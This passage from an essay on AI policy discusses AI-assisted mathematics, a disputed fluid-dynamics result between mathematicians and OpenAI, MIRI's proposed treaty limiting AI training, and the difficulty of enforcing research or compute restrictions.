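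People remain a bottleneck even in mathematics. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50%. AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but it is still bad at other parts of the work. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many new uses, some of them practical, for the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understand them. Understanding them could take people years. If AI systems learn to do this, they might quickly find uses for old theories that human engineers have ignored, such as MIRI's, and secrecy could no longer prevent it because those theories are already published.

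An episode in September shows how close together human and machine results can come. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough, made with Levent Alpöge, on how solutions of the equations for an ideal fluid can become infinite in a finite time. The next day, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a related result for a more realistic fluid. Buckmaster alleged misconduct by OpenAI, but the dates alone don't show whether either result influenced the other. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The human breakthrough therefore came partly from building on other people's ideas, which a secrecy policy is meant to slow.

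### From silence to law

MIRI now wants governments to restrict AI research in ways that voluntary secrecy can't. In November 2025, its governance researchers drafted a treaty that would limit the size of AI training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was still discussing an international agreement in May 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

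A law has a clear advantage over MIRI's 2018 policy because it also binds people who aren't worried. This addresses the complaint that individual restraint only removes the most careful researchers from the field. A law could also gain much more time than one institute's silence, so it might help even if alignment needs decades of serial work. But a mistaken judgement about which research is dangerous would affect everybody, not just one institute.

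Restrictions would be difficult to enforce. Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post the results online, and he considers a ban on such work too unlikely to be worth discussing. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and courts later struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. The researchers he worries about most also tend to describe their work as safer than language models, and he expects regulators to believe them.

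Limits on computing power are easier to check, since large data centres are hard to hide, but they would do little against an algorithm that runs on one graphics card. A ban on research is therefore most necessary if Byrnes is right about the hardware, which is also when it would be hardest to enforce. Inspectors would have a better chance against a laboratory that used thousands of AI agents to search for the idea, because the agents would need a data centre.
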